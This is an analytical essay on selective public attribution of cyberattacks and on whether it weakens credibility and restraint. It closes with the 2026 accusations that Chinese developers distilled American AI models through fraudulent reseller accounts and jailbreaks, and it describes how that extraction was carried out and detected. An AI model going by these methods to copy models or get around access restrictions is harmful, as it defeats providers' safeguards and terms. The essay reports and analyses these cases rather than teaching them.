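In November 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing its films and emails. They later demanded that the studio withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea. It cited overlaps with the malware, infrastructure and tools of earlier North Korean attacks, but gave no specifics.

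Florian Egloff traces the dispute in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*. Two days before the FBI's statement, the journalist Kim Zetter had called the evidence for a state attack circumstantial and said activists were more likely to be responsible. Robert Graham, a security specialist, called the FBI's evidence "nonsense", and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier was deeply sceptical. People at two security companies, Norse and Taia Global, said their own analysis pointed to other culprits, which brought their companies some attention. Russia sided with North Korea and complained that the Americans had shown no direct evidence.

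In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, disclosed that the hackers had failed to mask their real internet addresses. Sceptics immediately challenged this. Egloff thinks the disclosures weakened the government's case by giving critics specific data to explain in other ways. Richard Bejtlich, another security specialist, thought the remaining doubters' real quarrel was with government authority, so nothing from the FBI would persuade them.

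Taia Global later reported that Russian hackers were still inside Sony's network. Its source was a Russian hacker who claimed to have been a contractor for the Russian state, so at least one of the rival theories had weaker evidence than the FBI's.

### What doubters objected to over the Democratic National Committee

In June 2016 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and the security company CrowdStrike blamed two Russian espionage groups for breaking into the DNC's network. Several other security companies agreed. The day after the accusation, Russian military intelligence created a fictitious hacker, Guccifer 2.0, who claimed responsibility and offered stolen documents as proof. RT, a broadcaster funded by the Russian government, spread the story.

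In July, Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president, blamed "China, Russia, one of our many, many 'friends'". In a September debate he said it could also have been a 400-pound hacker, and after winning the election he said the intelligence agencies had "no idea" who was responsible.

The Intercept (2016) had a more principled reason for caution. It pointed out that few people are experts in cybersecurity and that "the Iraq debacle" was a reminder of the dangers of blind faith. The false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 are a reason to suspect error or invention, and that suspicion is what lowers belief in the worked example.

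American officials made their accusation easier to doubt by delaying it. Comey drafted an article blaming Russia in August 2016, but it was never published, and the government made no formal accusation until 7 October. Officials worried about seeming to interfere in the election. Egloff argues that their silence left room for the attackers' version of events. The government lost credibility because it was slow to accuse a rival, not because anyone thought it was protecting Russia.

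In Egloff's account of the two disputes, nobody objects that the United States kept quiet about its own hacking or that of its allies, although newspapers had been reporting the American role in Stuxnet since 2012. People who doubted the accusations wanted better evidence, distrusted officials, or had something to gain from confusion. Two disputes are a small sample, and most of these doubters were American. Chinese and Russian officials do complain about double standards, but as the accused they would probably deny the charges anyway.

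### When later evidence supports the accuser

American prosecutors eventually published far more detail about the DNC and Sony attacks. In July 2018 they charged Russian military intelligence officers over the DNC intrusion, and that September they made public a complaint against a North Korean programmer over the Sony attack. Three days after the FBI issued an alert blaming North Korean hackers for the October 2026 theft from Binance, the company published its own findings, which also blamed them.

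Defenders of Western attribution can reply that an accuser with this record deserves to be believed even if it is selective about whom it accuses. This is a good reply, because each confirmed accusation is direct evidence that the rate of false ones is closer to 10% than to 40%, while selectivity is at most indirect evidence that the rate is higher.

Still, the prosecutors worked for the government that had made the accusations, and the men they charged have not contested the evidence in court. Nobody publishes the share of accusations that later evidence has confirmed, and governments have little incentive to publicize those that now look weak. Supporting evidence can also arrive too late to change many minds. Seth Rogen, who co-directed *The Interview*, told an interviewer in 2018 that he still did not believe North Korea was responsible. Even if many charges against Russia prove correct,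 Britain's allies will be no more likely to speak publicly about another case like Belgacom.

### Familiar enemies and trusted friends

Selective accusations may simply match what audiences at home already expect. In *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, Schulzke (2018) argues that people dislike ambiguity about threatening events and settle on an explanation before investigators have finished. With so little public information, they rely on the few accounts that political leaders offer and blame familiar enemies. Over time, the secrecy also encourages conspiratorial thinking. Because a confident finding may take months, voters struggle to hold politicians to account for what they said in the first week.

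If Schulzke is right, most people won't notice that a government has left out its allies, because they never suspected them. The theory also predicts that people will eventually distrust official accounts, though because of secrecy and delay. Schulzke draws on research into psychology and the media and does not measure reactions to particular accusations.

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, did measure them, in a discrete-choice experiment with 2,025 Americans. Respondents chose between pairs of invented scenarios that varied several features at once. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario, and 40% certain that the United Kingdom had in the other. The scenarios also varied the proposed retaliation and the risk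 of escalation.

Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, and the researchers estimated that public support required about 60% certainty. But that threshold varied by suspect. At 50% certainty, respondents were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. The suspect's standing as an ally or rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

So Americans give allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals, much as their government does, which makes them less likely to punish it for doing so. But the experiment measured support for retaliation, and respondents learned from the scenario how certain the intelligence was. Someone can accept that there is a 50% chance Britain did it and still not want to retaliate. The results are therefore better evidence of whom Americans will punish than of whom they believe.

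In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2022) ran two survey experiments to see how endorsements from politicians, intelligence agencies and independent experts affected Americans' confidence in an attribution and their support for retribution. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about how much of a cyber threat Russia was, but much of this looked like party loyalty. In one experiment, Democrats seemed to hold back support for retribution mainly to avoid endorsing a proposal by President Trump. In the other, supporters of both parties responded similarly to expert assessments, and both were much more receptive to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies.

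That preference fits the credibility argument, since independent experts have less obvious political reasons to accuse anyone. But other explanations fit just as well. People may think experts know more about computers, or may dislike spy agencies for reasons unrelated to whom the agencies accuse. Neither team told respondents that the accuser had kept quiet about an ally, so their experiments cannot show whether learning this would have changed anyone's mind.

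Few people may notice on their own when a government stays silent, since even open criticism reaches only part of the public. In an experiment with more than 3,600 American adults, *Public Opinion Cost and Benefit of International Shaming and Abstention* found that internationalists were more likely than isolationists to respond to symbolic statements about other countries' human rights records. A statement that a government never made is even harder to notice, unless a journalist or the accused state points it out.

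### Audiences in non-aligned countries

Foreigners may judge American accusations more harshly than Americans do. The best evidence is Chaudoin and Lim (2025), *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*. In October 2024 they surveyed 6,742 people, about 1,700 each in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. None of these countries is firmly aligned with the West or its rivals, and none joined the sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine.

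The researchers first asked respondents how likely they thought it was that Russia had committed war crimes in Ukraine, and how much they trusted the United States and the International Criminal Court (ICC). Some respondents then read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes, others read that the ICC had, and a control group read neither accusation.

On average, the American accusation made respondents less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to support measures such as sanctions. The ICC's accusation generally had small positive effects, many of them too small to distinguish from chance, but it did significantly better than the American one. The accusations also lowered trust in the United States as a source of information and raised trust in the ICC.

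Chaudoin and Lim explain this with a model that resembles the worked example, except that observers are also unsure how reliable the accuser is. An observer remembers it being right α times and wrong β times, and starts with a belief π that the accused is guilty. After an accusation, the belief becomes

πα / (πα + (1 − π)β)

An observer who thinks an accusation is 30% likely to be true raises that estimate to 39% if the accuser has been right six times out of ten. If the accuser has been right only four times out of ten, the observer lowers it to 22%, because an accusation from a source that is usually wrong is evidence against the claim.

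The observer also revises their trust in the accuser. If the accuser has been right four times out of ten, an observer who was 30% sure of Russia's guilt before the accusation lowers that trust from 40% to about 38%. An observer who was already 80% sure raises it to 43%, because the accuser has agreed with them. A distrusted government that keeps making unwelcome accusations can therefore make its next one less persuasive.

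The survey results broadly matched these predictions, but the explanation for the backlash assumes a lot about what observers believe. To become less convinced of Russia's guilt after a US accusation, an observer has to think that the United States is more likely to accuse Russia when Russia is innocent than when it is guilty. Some respondents may really believe this, while others may have used the question to express their dislike of the United States.

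The experiment also concerned war crimes, where investigators can photograph the damage and interview witnesses. Hacking accusations usually come with less evidence that outsiders can check, so trust in the accuser should matter more. But it is unclear how much of the distrust comes from selectivity. Respondents may have been thinking of the invasion of Iraq, American policy in the Middle East or their own country's disputes with Washington.

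Chaudoin and Lim leave silence out of their model, partly because respondents in an experiment do not know what else they might have been told. They also think news consumers seldom consider the stories an outlet chose not to run. They did not test this assumption, but if it is right, selectivity will seldom damage an accuser until somebody points it out.

Other research suggests that non-aligned publics do not judge all countries alike. Chaudoin and Lim cite an experiment by Burcu Bayram, Keels and Tokdemir in Turkey, the United States and Germany, in which respondents wanted allies punished less harshly than adversaries for human rights abuses. They also cite work by Mattingly and Sundquist, who found that Chinese verbal attacks on the United States backfired with Indian respondents. If that result extends to accusations about cyber operations, China's counter-accusations may do little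 to win over India.

Third countries might doubt even an impartial accuser. *Can You Have It Both Ways*, a study of attacks that nobody claims, proposes that victims and bystanders reach different conclusions about the culprit, whatever information they have, because they react to the attack with different emotions. For example, an Indian may doubt an American accusation simply because they are less angry about the attack than an American would be.

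Criticising another country can also improve the critic's standing. *Champions and Pariahs* describes a survey experiment in which American respondents saw one foreign country criticise another over human rights. The criticism damaged the target's reputation and improved the critic's, and the size of both effects depended on relations between the countries involved. This shows that the penalty for accusing others is not universal, though it does not contradict the results from the four non-aligned countries, since the respondents were American.

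### Whether an accusation has to be believed

A discounted accusation loses most of its value when someone has to be persuaded to act on it. In the worked example, an accusation from a trusted government raises belief to 77%, above the 60% threshold that Jardine and colleagues found, while one from a government suspected of false charges raises it to 46%, below the threshold. The comparison is rough because the threshold refers to the certainty that officials report, not to what the public privately believes. *Responding to uncertainty*, another study of support for retaliation, also treats the certainty of an attribution as important, along with its timing.

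The United States seems to have plenty of credibility at home. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll from January 2021, shortly after the discovery that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The White House did not formally accuse Russian intelligence until April, but at least seven in ten Americans of every political affiliation already supported further sanctions on Russia, and nearly half of both Democrats and Republicans favoured retaliating with cyberattacks.

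Some uses of an accusation hardly depend on whether people believe it. After the October 2026 theft from Binance, for example, other exchanges could block the addresses on the FBI's list without knowing whether North Korea controlled them, because blocking a thief's wallet does little harm even if the thief has been misidentified.

Foreign governments have other things to consider, and may not base their response on an accusation's credibility at all. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects that people who warn that hypocrisy is damaging assume an audience with no interests of its own. It argues that governments pursue goals together with allies, and would gain little by sacrificing those goals to an abstract idea of equality between states. On this view, a government will endorse an accusation it half believes if it wants American protection, and ignore one it finds convincing if it depends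 on Russian energy.

This objection is fair where a government's interests clearly favor one choice, but weaker where its interests are divided, because public opinion can then influence the decision. Sanctions on Russia work much less well unless India and Turkey also restrict trade. In both countries, the American accusation in Chaudoin and Lim's survey had to persuade people who had not already sided with America.

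## Whether selective accusation weakens restraint

A state shows restraint when it holds back from an operation it could carry out. Restraint does not depend on whether people believe accusations, because the accused state already knows what it did. Selective accusation could therefore weaken restraint even if everybody believes the accuser.

Selective accusation might weaken restraint in three ways. A rival may decide that the rule its accusers cite is a pretext for attacking it, and see no reason to follow the rule. An ally may learn from experience that nobody will name it, and stop worrying about embarrassment. And any government may take silence about one operation as permission for similar ones. Restraint should weaken among rivals in the first case, among allies in the second, and among all governments that notice the silence in the third.

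### Accusation as a way of making rules

Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis explain in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) how accusations might create restraint where no settled rule exists. Shaming normally relies on a rule that the accused already accepts. A government accused of torture, for example, denies the facts or disputes how the rule applies, but does not defend torture. Rules about cyber operations are much less settled, especially between rival blocs.

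They therefore treat an accusation as an "opening bid", in a passage Kristen Eichensehr quotes in her review for the legal site Jotwell. The accuser describes an operation, objects to it, and implies that nobody should do such things. Other states may accept the proposed rule, accept it only in some situations, or reject it. If enough of them make similar accusations in later cases, a norm may form. It could eventually become customary law if states come to believe they are legally bound to follow it.

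Selective accusation makes it unclear what norm the accuser is proposing. If the United States condemns destructive attacks by Russia and Iran but says nothing about Stuxnet, other governments cannot tell whether it is proposing that nobody may sabotage industrial equipment or only that its adversaries may not. They could accept the narrower version, which would make the exemption part of the norm. Eichensehr worries that false attributions would distort the record of what states do and what they consider unlawful. Governments could also distort that record by leaving some attacks unattributed.

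All UN member states have accepted the expert group's 2015 norms, although CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* notes that agreement alone has not been enough. Under one of those norms, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure. Russian hackers cut power in Ukraine in December 2015, a few months after the group issued its report, and again a year later. Finnemore and Hollis themselves observe that accused states deny the charge or decline to comment, "without changing behaviour".

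The denials might still be a small sign of progress, since governments also deny charges of torture. China's counter-accusation over its National Time Service Center also implies that hacking such a place is wrong, whoever does it. But spies denied their work long before anyone proposed these norms, and a government gives up nothing by issuing a denial.

It is hard to say how much of this failure comes from selectivity. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, blames a "punishment problem" in which Western leaders repeatedly warn about the gravity of these attacks, yet the attacks continue. Even-handed accusers who imposed no penalties might have had no more success.

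### What the leaks did to American hypocrisy

Finnemore and Henry Farrell had earlier argued that American double standards would harm the United States once they were exposed. They wrote their 2013 essay *The End of Hypocrisy* after Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden had leaked large numbers of secret American documents. In a passage reproduced in Hot Air's *The end of U.S. hypocrisy* (2013), they say that American hypocrisy matters more than other countries' because the United States built much of the international order and justifies it with liberal ideas. Other governments had tolerated the gap between its words and its conduct as long as they could ignore it.

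The essay's opening, which appears in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013), predicted that allies would find it harder to overlook what Washington did in secret, that adversaries could more easily justify their own conduct, and that the United States might eventually have to start practising what it preached.

Farrell and Finnemore predicted that American attempts to distinguish spying for security from stealing commercial secrets would "likely fall on deaf ears". Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation, an American think tank, replied in *Hypocrisy Hype* that if the distinction is genuine, the charge of hypocrisy fails. Farrell (2014) reposted the exchange in *More on US hypocrisy* for readers to discuss.

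Later events went against the "deaf ears" prediction. In September 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks, President Xi Jinping publicly accepted a version of the American distinction, and G20 leaders endorsed it that November. The exposure of American spying did not stop them from accepting the rule, though their agreement does not show that they thought the United States was sincere.

The prediction about allies was partly right. Chancellor Angela Merkel complained in October 2013 about reports that the NSA had monitored her phone. In January 2014 President Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close friends and allies without a compelling national security purpose. This limited commitment to restraint followed a leak and an ally's complaint. But the Belgian government never formally accused Britain over Belgacom, even after the operation was exposed.

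Adversaries have used the leaks to justify themselves, but it is less clear that the leaks led them to hack more. The Chinese military group known as APT1 had been stealing from foreign companies since 2006, long before Snowden's leaks gave Beijing a convenient way to answer accusations.

It is also hard to blame selectivity for what adversaries did. Stuxnet would have set a precedent for sabotage and given Iran the same reason to retaliate even if the United States had never accused anyone of hacking. Blaming selective accusation as well would require showing that condemning others made matters worse than the operation alone did.

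### Hiding behind the most suspect state

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how one state's bad reputation can make other states less restrained. In its mathematical model, several potential attackers face one defender. After a possible attack, the defender sees imperfect evidence of who was responsible and decides whether to retaliate. It gains from punishing the right state and loses from punishing the wrong one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough. An attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the extra risk of punishment.

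If there are no false alarms and each attacker has the same number of opportunities, the defender's belief that state *i* was responsible is

*pᵢqᵢ* / (*p₁q₁* + *p₂q₂* + …)

where *p* is how often a state takes an opportunity to attack and *q* is how often its attacks leave the kind of evidence found.

Suppose 60% of state B's attacks leave a certain kind of malware, and 30% of state A's do. If both attack equally often, there is a 67% chance that an attack with that malware came from B. If A attacks three times as often as B, the chance falls to 40%. A defender that needs to be at least 50% sure would punish B in the first case but not in the second. B then escapes punishment because A attacks more often, even though B's own behavior hasn't changed.

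B therefore attacks more, which makes A less suspect when the evidence is ambiguous, so A attacks more too. Baliga and colleagues prove that this escalation is limited. The model has a single equilibrium because suspicion depends on how often states attack relative to each other, and they cannot all become less suspect at once.

One of their examples shows how better detection can end deterrence. Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but it identifies the source of the others well enough to punish both countries. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it was missing, but they look Saudi. Because it can no longer trust evidence that points to Saudi Arabia, it stops retaliating on that evidence,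 and Saudi Arabia attacks more. This makes attacks that look Israeli more likely to be Saudi than before, and Iran's confidence that they are Israeli falls from 76% to 67%, below its threshold. Iran then never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

Real attackers exploit other states' reputations. When Russian military intelligence attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, it used North Korean internet addresses. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools in the Middle East. In 1998, the Pentagon initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

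Baliga and colleagues conclude that the United States should not concentrate only on Russia and China. In a version of the argument for general readers, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that doing so "tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive". They would direct more retaliation at the states that are easiest to deter, such as those whose attacks are easy to trace, even if other states are more aggressive.

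Their warning concerns adversaries, and extending it to allies takes some inference. The model allows the defender to be more willing to punish some states than others, and greater willingness never increases attacks by anyone. This implies that a defender that will not punish its ally invites more attacks from that ally. Those attacks make ambiguous evidence against rivals less convincing, so exempting an ally from punishment could weaken the rivals' restraint as well.

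But the punishment in the model is retaliation, which harms the attacker. Treating a public accusation as a mild form of retaliation goes beyond what Baliga and colleagues proved, and its effect should be weaker. The argument also requires allies and rivals to attack the same victim and leave evidence similar enough for the victim to mistake one for the other. Belgian investigators eventually concluded that British intelligence was responsible for the Belgacom operation, so confusion does not explain their government's silence.

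Blaming only states that are already often accused might also distort how outsiders judge new attacks. In the model, the defender correctly estimates how often each state attacks, but journalists, security companies and smaller governments have to rely largely on the public record. Suppose A and B attack equally often, but so many accusations name A that outsiders think it attacks three times as often. If the evidence from a new attack is twice as likely under B as under A, outsiders will put the probability that B was responsible at 40% when it should be 67%. A's reputation can therefore help B avoid blame. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it, and the Olympic and Middle Eastern examples both involve one frequently accused state imitating another.

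### What exposure did to eight hacking groups

All these arguments assume that public accusations restrain somebody. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a report by nine postgraduate students, tested this by comparing the dates of public disclosures with hacking groups' later activity. The students counted only disclosures that should harm the hackers, such as those revealing their tools, methods or identities, and then interviewed specialists in companies, government and universities. Their summary refers to nine groups but lists eight.

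| Group | Linked to | What happened after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| APT1 | China | Back to normal 153 days after a 2013 report; no recognisable activity after US charges in 2014 |
| APT10 | China | Stopped for 8 to 10 weeks after a 2017 report; disappeared after US charges in 2018 |
| APT33 | Iran | Carried on, with no clear response |
| APT34 | Iran | Stopped for 8 to 10 weeks after a large leak |
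| APT38 | North Korea | Carried on despite US charges in 2018 |
| APT28 | Russia | Stopped for about three months after US charges in 2018 |
| APT29 | Russia | Carried on, sometimes more actively |
| Cobalt | Criminals | Carried on |

The students concluded that exposure often hinders hackers, who have to replace tools and servers, but that it "unequivocally failed" as a deterrent. Even the two apparent successes, both against Chinese groups, are doubtful, since China probably moved the people and targets to other groups. Some hackers improved because they had to keep rebuilding their tools and servers. APT29 used news about its own exposure as bait in later emails.

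The students attribute China's stronger reaction to its concern for its image and its wish to attract foreign business. They suggest that Russia may enjoy publicity that makes it look powerful, and that North Korea has little left to lose. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* traces the policy of naming and shaming to a 2013 report by the security company Mandiant on the Chinese group APT1. If the students are right, the American approach was built on an unusual case.

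The students had only public information, so a group that seemed to vanish may have become harder to recognise. They also chose notorious groups that had survived many disclosures. A government that never started a hacking programme because it feared exposure would not appear in their sample.

Still, the results put a rough limit on what an ally gains from being spared public accusation. Exposure typically set these groups back a couple of months at most, and some not at all. Much of that delay came from the technical details, which a company can publish without naming a state, so an ally that escapes blame can still lose its tools. When Google fixed the flaws that a Western government's hackers were using in 2020, it ended their operation without naming the government.

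If being publicly accused barely deters states, accusing them selectively can't weaken deterrence much. China may be the exception, so its 2015 agreement with the United States is especially important.

### The disputed agreement of 2015

In September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over computer networks to benefit its companies. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. The United States had brought its first charges over commercial spying 16 months earlier, and the administration had signaled that it was preparing sanctions.

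Chinese intrusions into American companies did decline, but in June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. That timing fits the charges of May 2014 better than it fits Xi's promise. It also fits changes inside China, where Xi was reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officials, some of whom may have been selling stolen data privately. Or China may have given the work to fewer, more careful hackers in its civilian intelligence service, so that outsiders saw fewer intrusions.

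The apparent restraint did not last. In December 2018 the United States charged two alleged members of APT10 with a long campaign of commercial theft, and American officials accused China of breaking its promise. By then a trade war between the two countries had removed much of the goodwill that China might have wanted to protect.

Public charges backed by a threat of sanctions probably produced a partial and temporary reduction. Even this modest success counts against the view that selectivity ruins restraint. The United States obtained the promise after newspapers had described its part in Stuxnet and its spying on allies, neither of which it acknowledged at the time. It could do so because the rule covered only a kind of theft that the United States said it did not commit. China might well have rejected a rule against all sabotage or all spying as a pretext, since the United States had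 no intention of following such a rule either.

### Criticism from friends

Human rights researchers have measured selectivity much more thoroughly. Since 2008 the UN has reviewed every member state's human rights record through the Universal Periodic Review. Other governments make recommendations, and the state under review must say publicly which ones it accepts. Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 of these recommendations in *The relational politics of shame* (2017).

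Terman and Voeten sorted the recommendations into three levels of severity. States accepted 96% of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for very little, and 56% of the most severe, which demanded a change in behaviour. The researchers then compared governments that had close ties to each other with those that did not, measuring closeness by UN votes, military alliances, arms sales and foreign aid.

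As critics of the process had complained, governments were more lenient with their friends. But states were also more likely to accept recommendations from friends. A state was about six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation if the critic's UN voting record was closer to its own by one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries. For the most severe recommendations, the increase was eight points. States were also about five points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that sold them arms. A formal alliance made a clear difference only when the researchers left voting records out of the calculation.

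These comparisons account for the subject and severity of each recommendation and for stable differences between countries. Terman and Voeten attribute the result to what the critic risks by criticizing. A government can dismiss a rival's complaint as an attempt to damage its reputation. A friendly government has little reason to complain unless it cares about the issue, and ignoring its complaint could harm a useful relationship.

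The evidence is limited, partly because states do not always carry out the recommendations they accept. By one count, they had at least partly carried out 48% of accepted recommendations after two and a half years, compared with 19% of the others, but they may accept what they already plan to do. Friendly governments may also choose demands they know the state under review can meet. States under review have an incentive to ask friendly governments to take part, and three levels of severity cannot capture every difference between an easy demand and a hard one.

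A later study of the same UN process, by Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun (2022), found that governments tend to criticise adversaries on subjects that threaten the target's hold on power, and friends on safer ones. In her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman argues that criticism from adversaries often provokes a counterproductive response. This supports the idea that targets see a rival's criticism as a pretext, though they may be reacting more to who the critic is than to whom the critic has spared.

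If the same pattern holds for hacking, governments are withholding the accusations most likely to work. Merkel's complaint to Obama is one example. Another came in November 2021, when the United States blacklisted the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru. Later that month the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The blacklisting was a penalty as well as a criticism, and Israel had other reasons to worry about the scandal, but the cut still looks large next to the roughly three months that the Russian group APT28 lost after American charges.

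Terman and Voeten also suggest that silence may work as permission. Saudi Arabia might improve if its allies criticised it, but their acquiescence may embolden it to continue. They did not test this. In cyber operations, silence is probably a weaker signal of approval, because governments keep quiet about most of what they detect. Predatory Sparrow has claimed attacks in Iran since 2021, and no Western government has officially blamed Israel. If Israel is behind the group, that silence may have reassured it, but a country at war with Iran needed little encouragement.

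### Whether partial enforcement is better than none

Defenders of current practice can reply that enforcing a sound rule against some offenders is better than not enforcing it at all. If Russian hackers leave a hospital alone because they fear exposure, the hospital still benefits, even though Britain escaped blame for Belgacom. The UN reviews give this reply some support, since governments accept more than half of the most severe recommendations they receive even though the reviews are openly political.

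The reply is strongest when the alternative to selective naming is naming no one. Allies would go unnamed in that case too, so exempting them does not reduce their restraint. Selective naming could weaken restraint more than naming no one only if it made rivals defiant, or if allies were more encouraged by being spared while others were blamed. Both are possible, but there is little evidence of either in cyber operations.

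Accusing only rivals restrains states less than accusing allies as well would. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals would run 400 operations and allies 40, and that the prospect of being named prevents 5% of each. Naming only rivals prevents 20 operations, and naming everyone prevents 22. If criticism from friends works four times as well, naming everyone prevents 28. The 8 allied operations are still far fewer than the 20 that selective naming prevents, but an accuser could prevent them without persuading any adversary.

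## Accusations about AI development so far

Governments have been making public accusations about AI development for less than two years. Most of these accusations concern theft, in which one company copies the capabilities of another's model. A few concern misuse, in which someone uses a finished model to do harm. Fewer still concern unsafe development, in which the work itself endangers outsiders, for instance because a developer loses control of a model while testing it. A company's development can be unsafe whether or not it copied a rival, and copying does not make it unsafe.

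### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, stores the answers, and trains the weaker model to give similar ones. Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the conclusions. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work and use the grades as a reward in further training.

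Companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, which nobody in the dispute objects to. American developers object when competitors distil their models without permission, usually through false accounts. *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai that criticises the American campaign, says that this breaks the developers' terms of use, but that no clear legal precedent settles whether it infringes their intellectual property.

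### The companies' allegations

The dispute began after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model rivalled leading American models at a much lower reported cost. Within days David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). He said there was "substantial evidence" but did not produce it.

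OpenAI made its own accusation in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had found that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. The report does not give the number of accounts or queries. OpenAI tied most of the distillation it saw to China, and occasionally some to Russia.

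Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Request data that led to specific researchers |
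| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

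In June, Anthropic accused a much larger company, Alibaba. It told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. An investigator would therefore have to find the pattern across accounts, and only Anthropic and the services that resell its models have access to enough of the traffic to do so.

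Mahmood (2026) said in written testimony to Congress that Google and xAI have made similar accusations. The charges are detailed and plausible, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic's post contains no account records or server addresses that an outsider could check. China's CNCERT published more than that when it accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

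Anthropic's figures also fit poorly with the attention DeepSeek has received, because DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted in February. Those exchanges could still have been useful, since DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, but they are much weaker evidence that DeepSeek owed its success to Claude.

### The White House memorandum

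On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum called NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He said they were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model ignore its restrictions. Asia Times quotes the passage at length.

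Kratsios posted on X that the United States "has evidence" of the campaigns, MeriTalk reported, but his memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), published soon afterwards, noted that the public debate still rested on what the targeted companies had disclosed. It supported sanctions on the Chinese developers but acknowledged that nobody had publicly shown how central distillation was to any one developer's work.

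The memo was also vaguer about the Chinese government's role than some headlines suggested. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* described the culprits as "China-backed". But Kratsios is quoted as saying that most of them were based in China, and a company can be based there without acting on the state's orders.

He added a safety argument to the charge of theft, writing that distillation let foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic had also warned that distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computers. Neither cited a test of a distilled model to support the claim.

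The memo came three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping (The Next Web). The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats privately to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Officials therefore probably knew the names that Kratsios left out of the memo. He may have omitted them to protect the summit, or to avoid having to prove a case against particular companies.

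### A public list of offenders

The day before the memo came out, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. As Just Security explains, the bill would give the administration 180 days to determine which "entities of concern" had extracted capabilities from American frontier models, and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The administration would have to report to Congress 30 days later, then update its findings every year for three years. The companies it identified would go on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".

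Officials would then vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, the trade blacklist that the United States used against NSO Group. The president could also block a company's property, but would not have to. The Just Security article argues that this discretion gives the United States leverage, because it can offer to hold back sanctions if a company stops. The same discretion would let a president spare a company for the sake of a trade deal.

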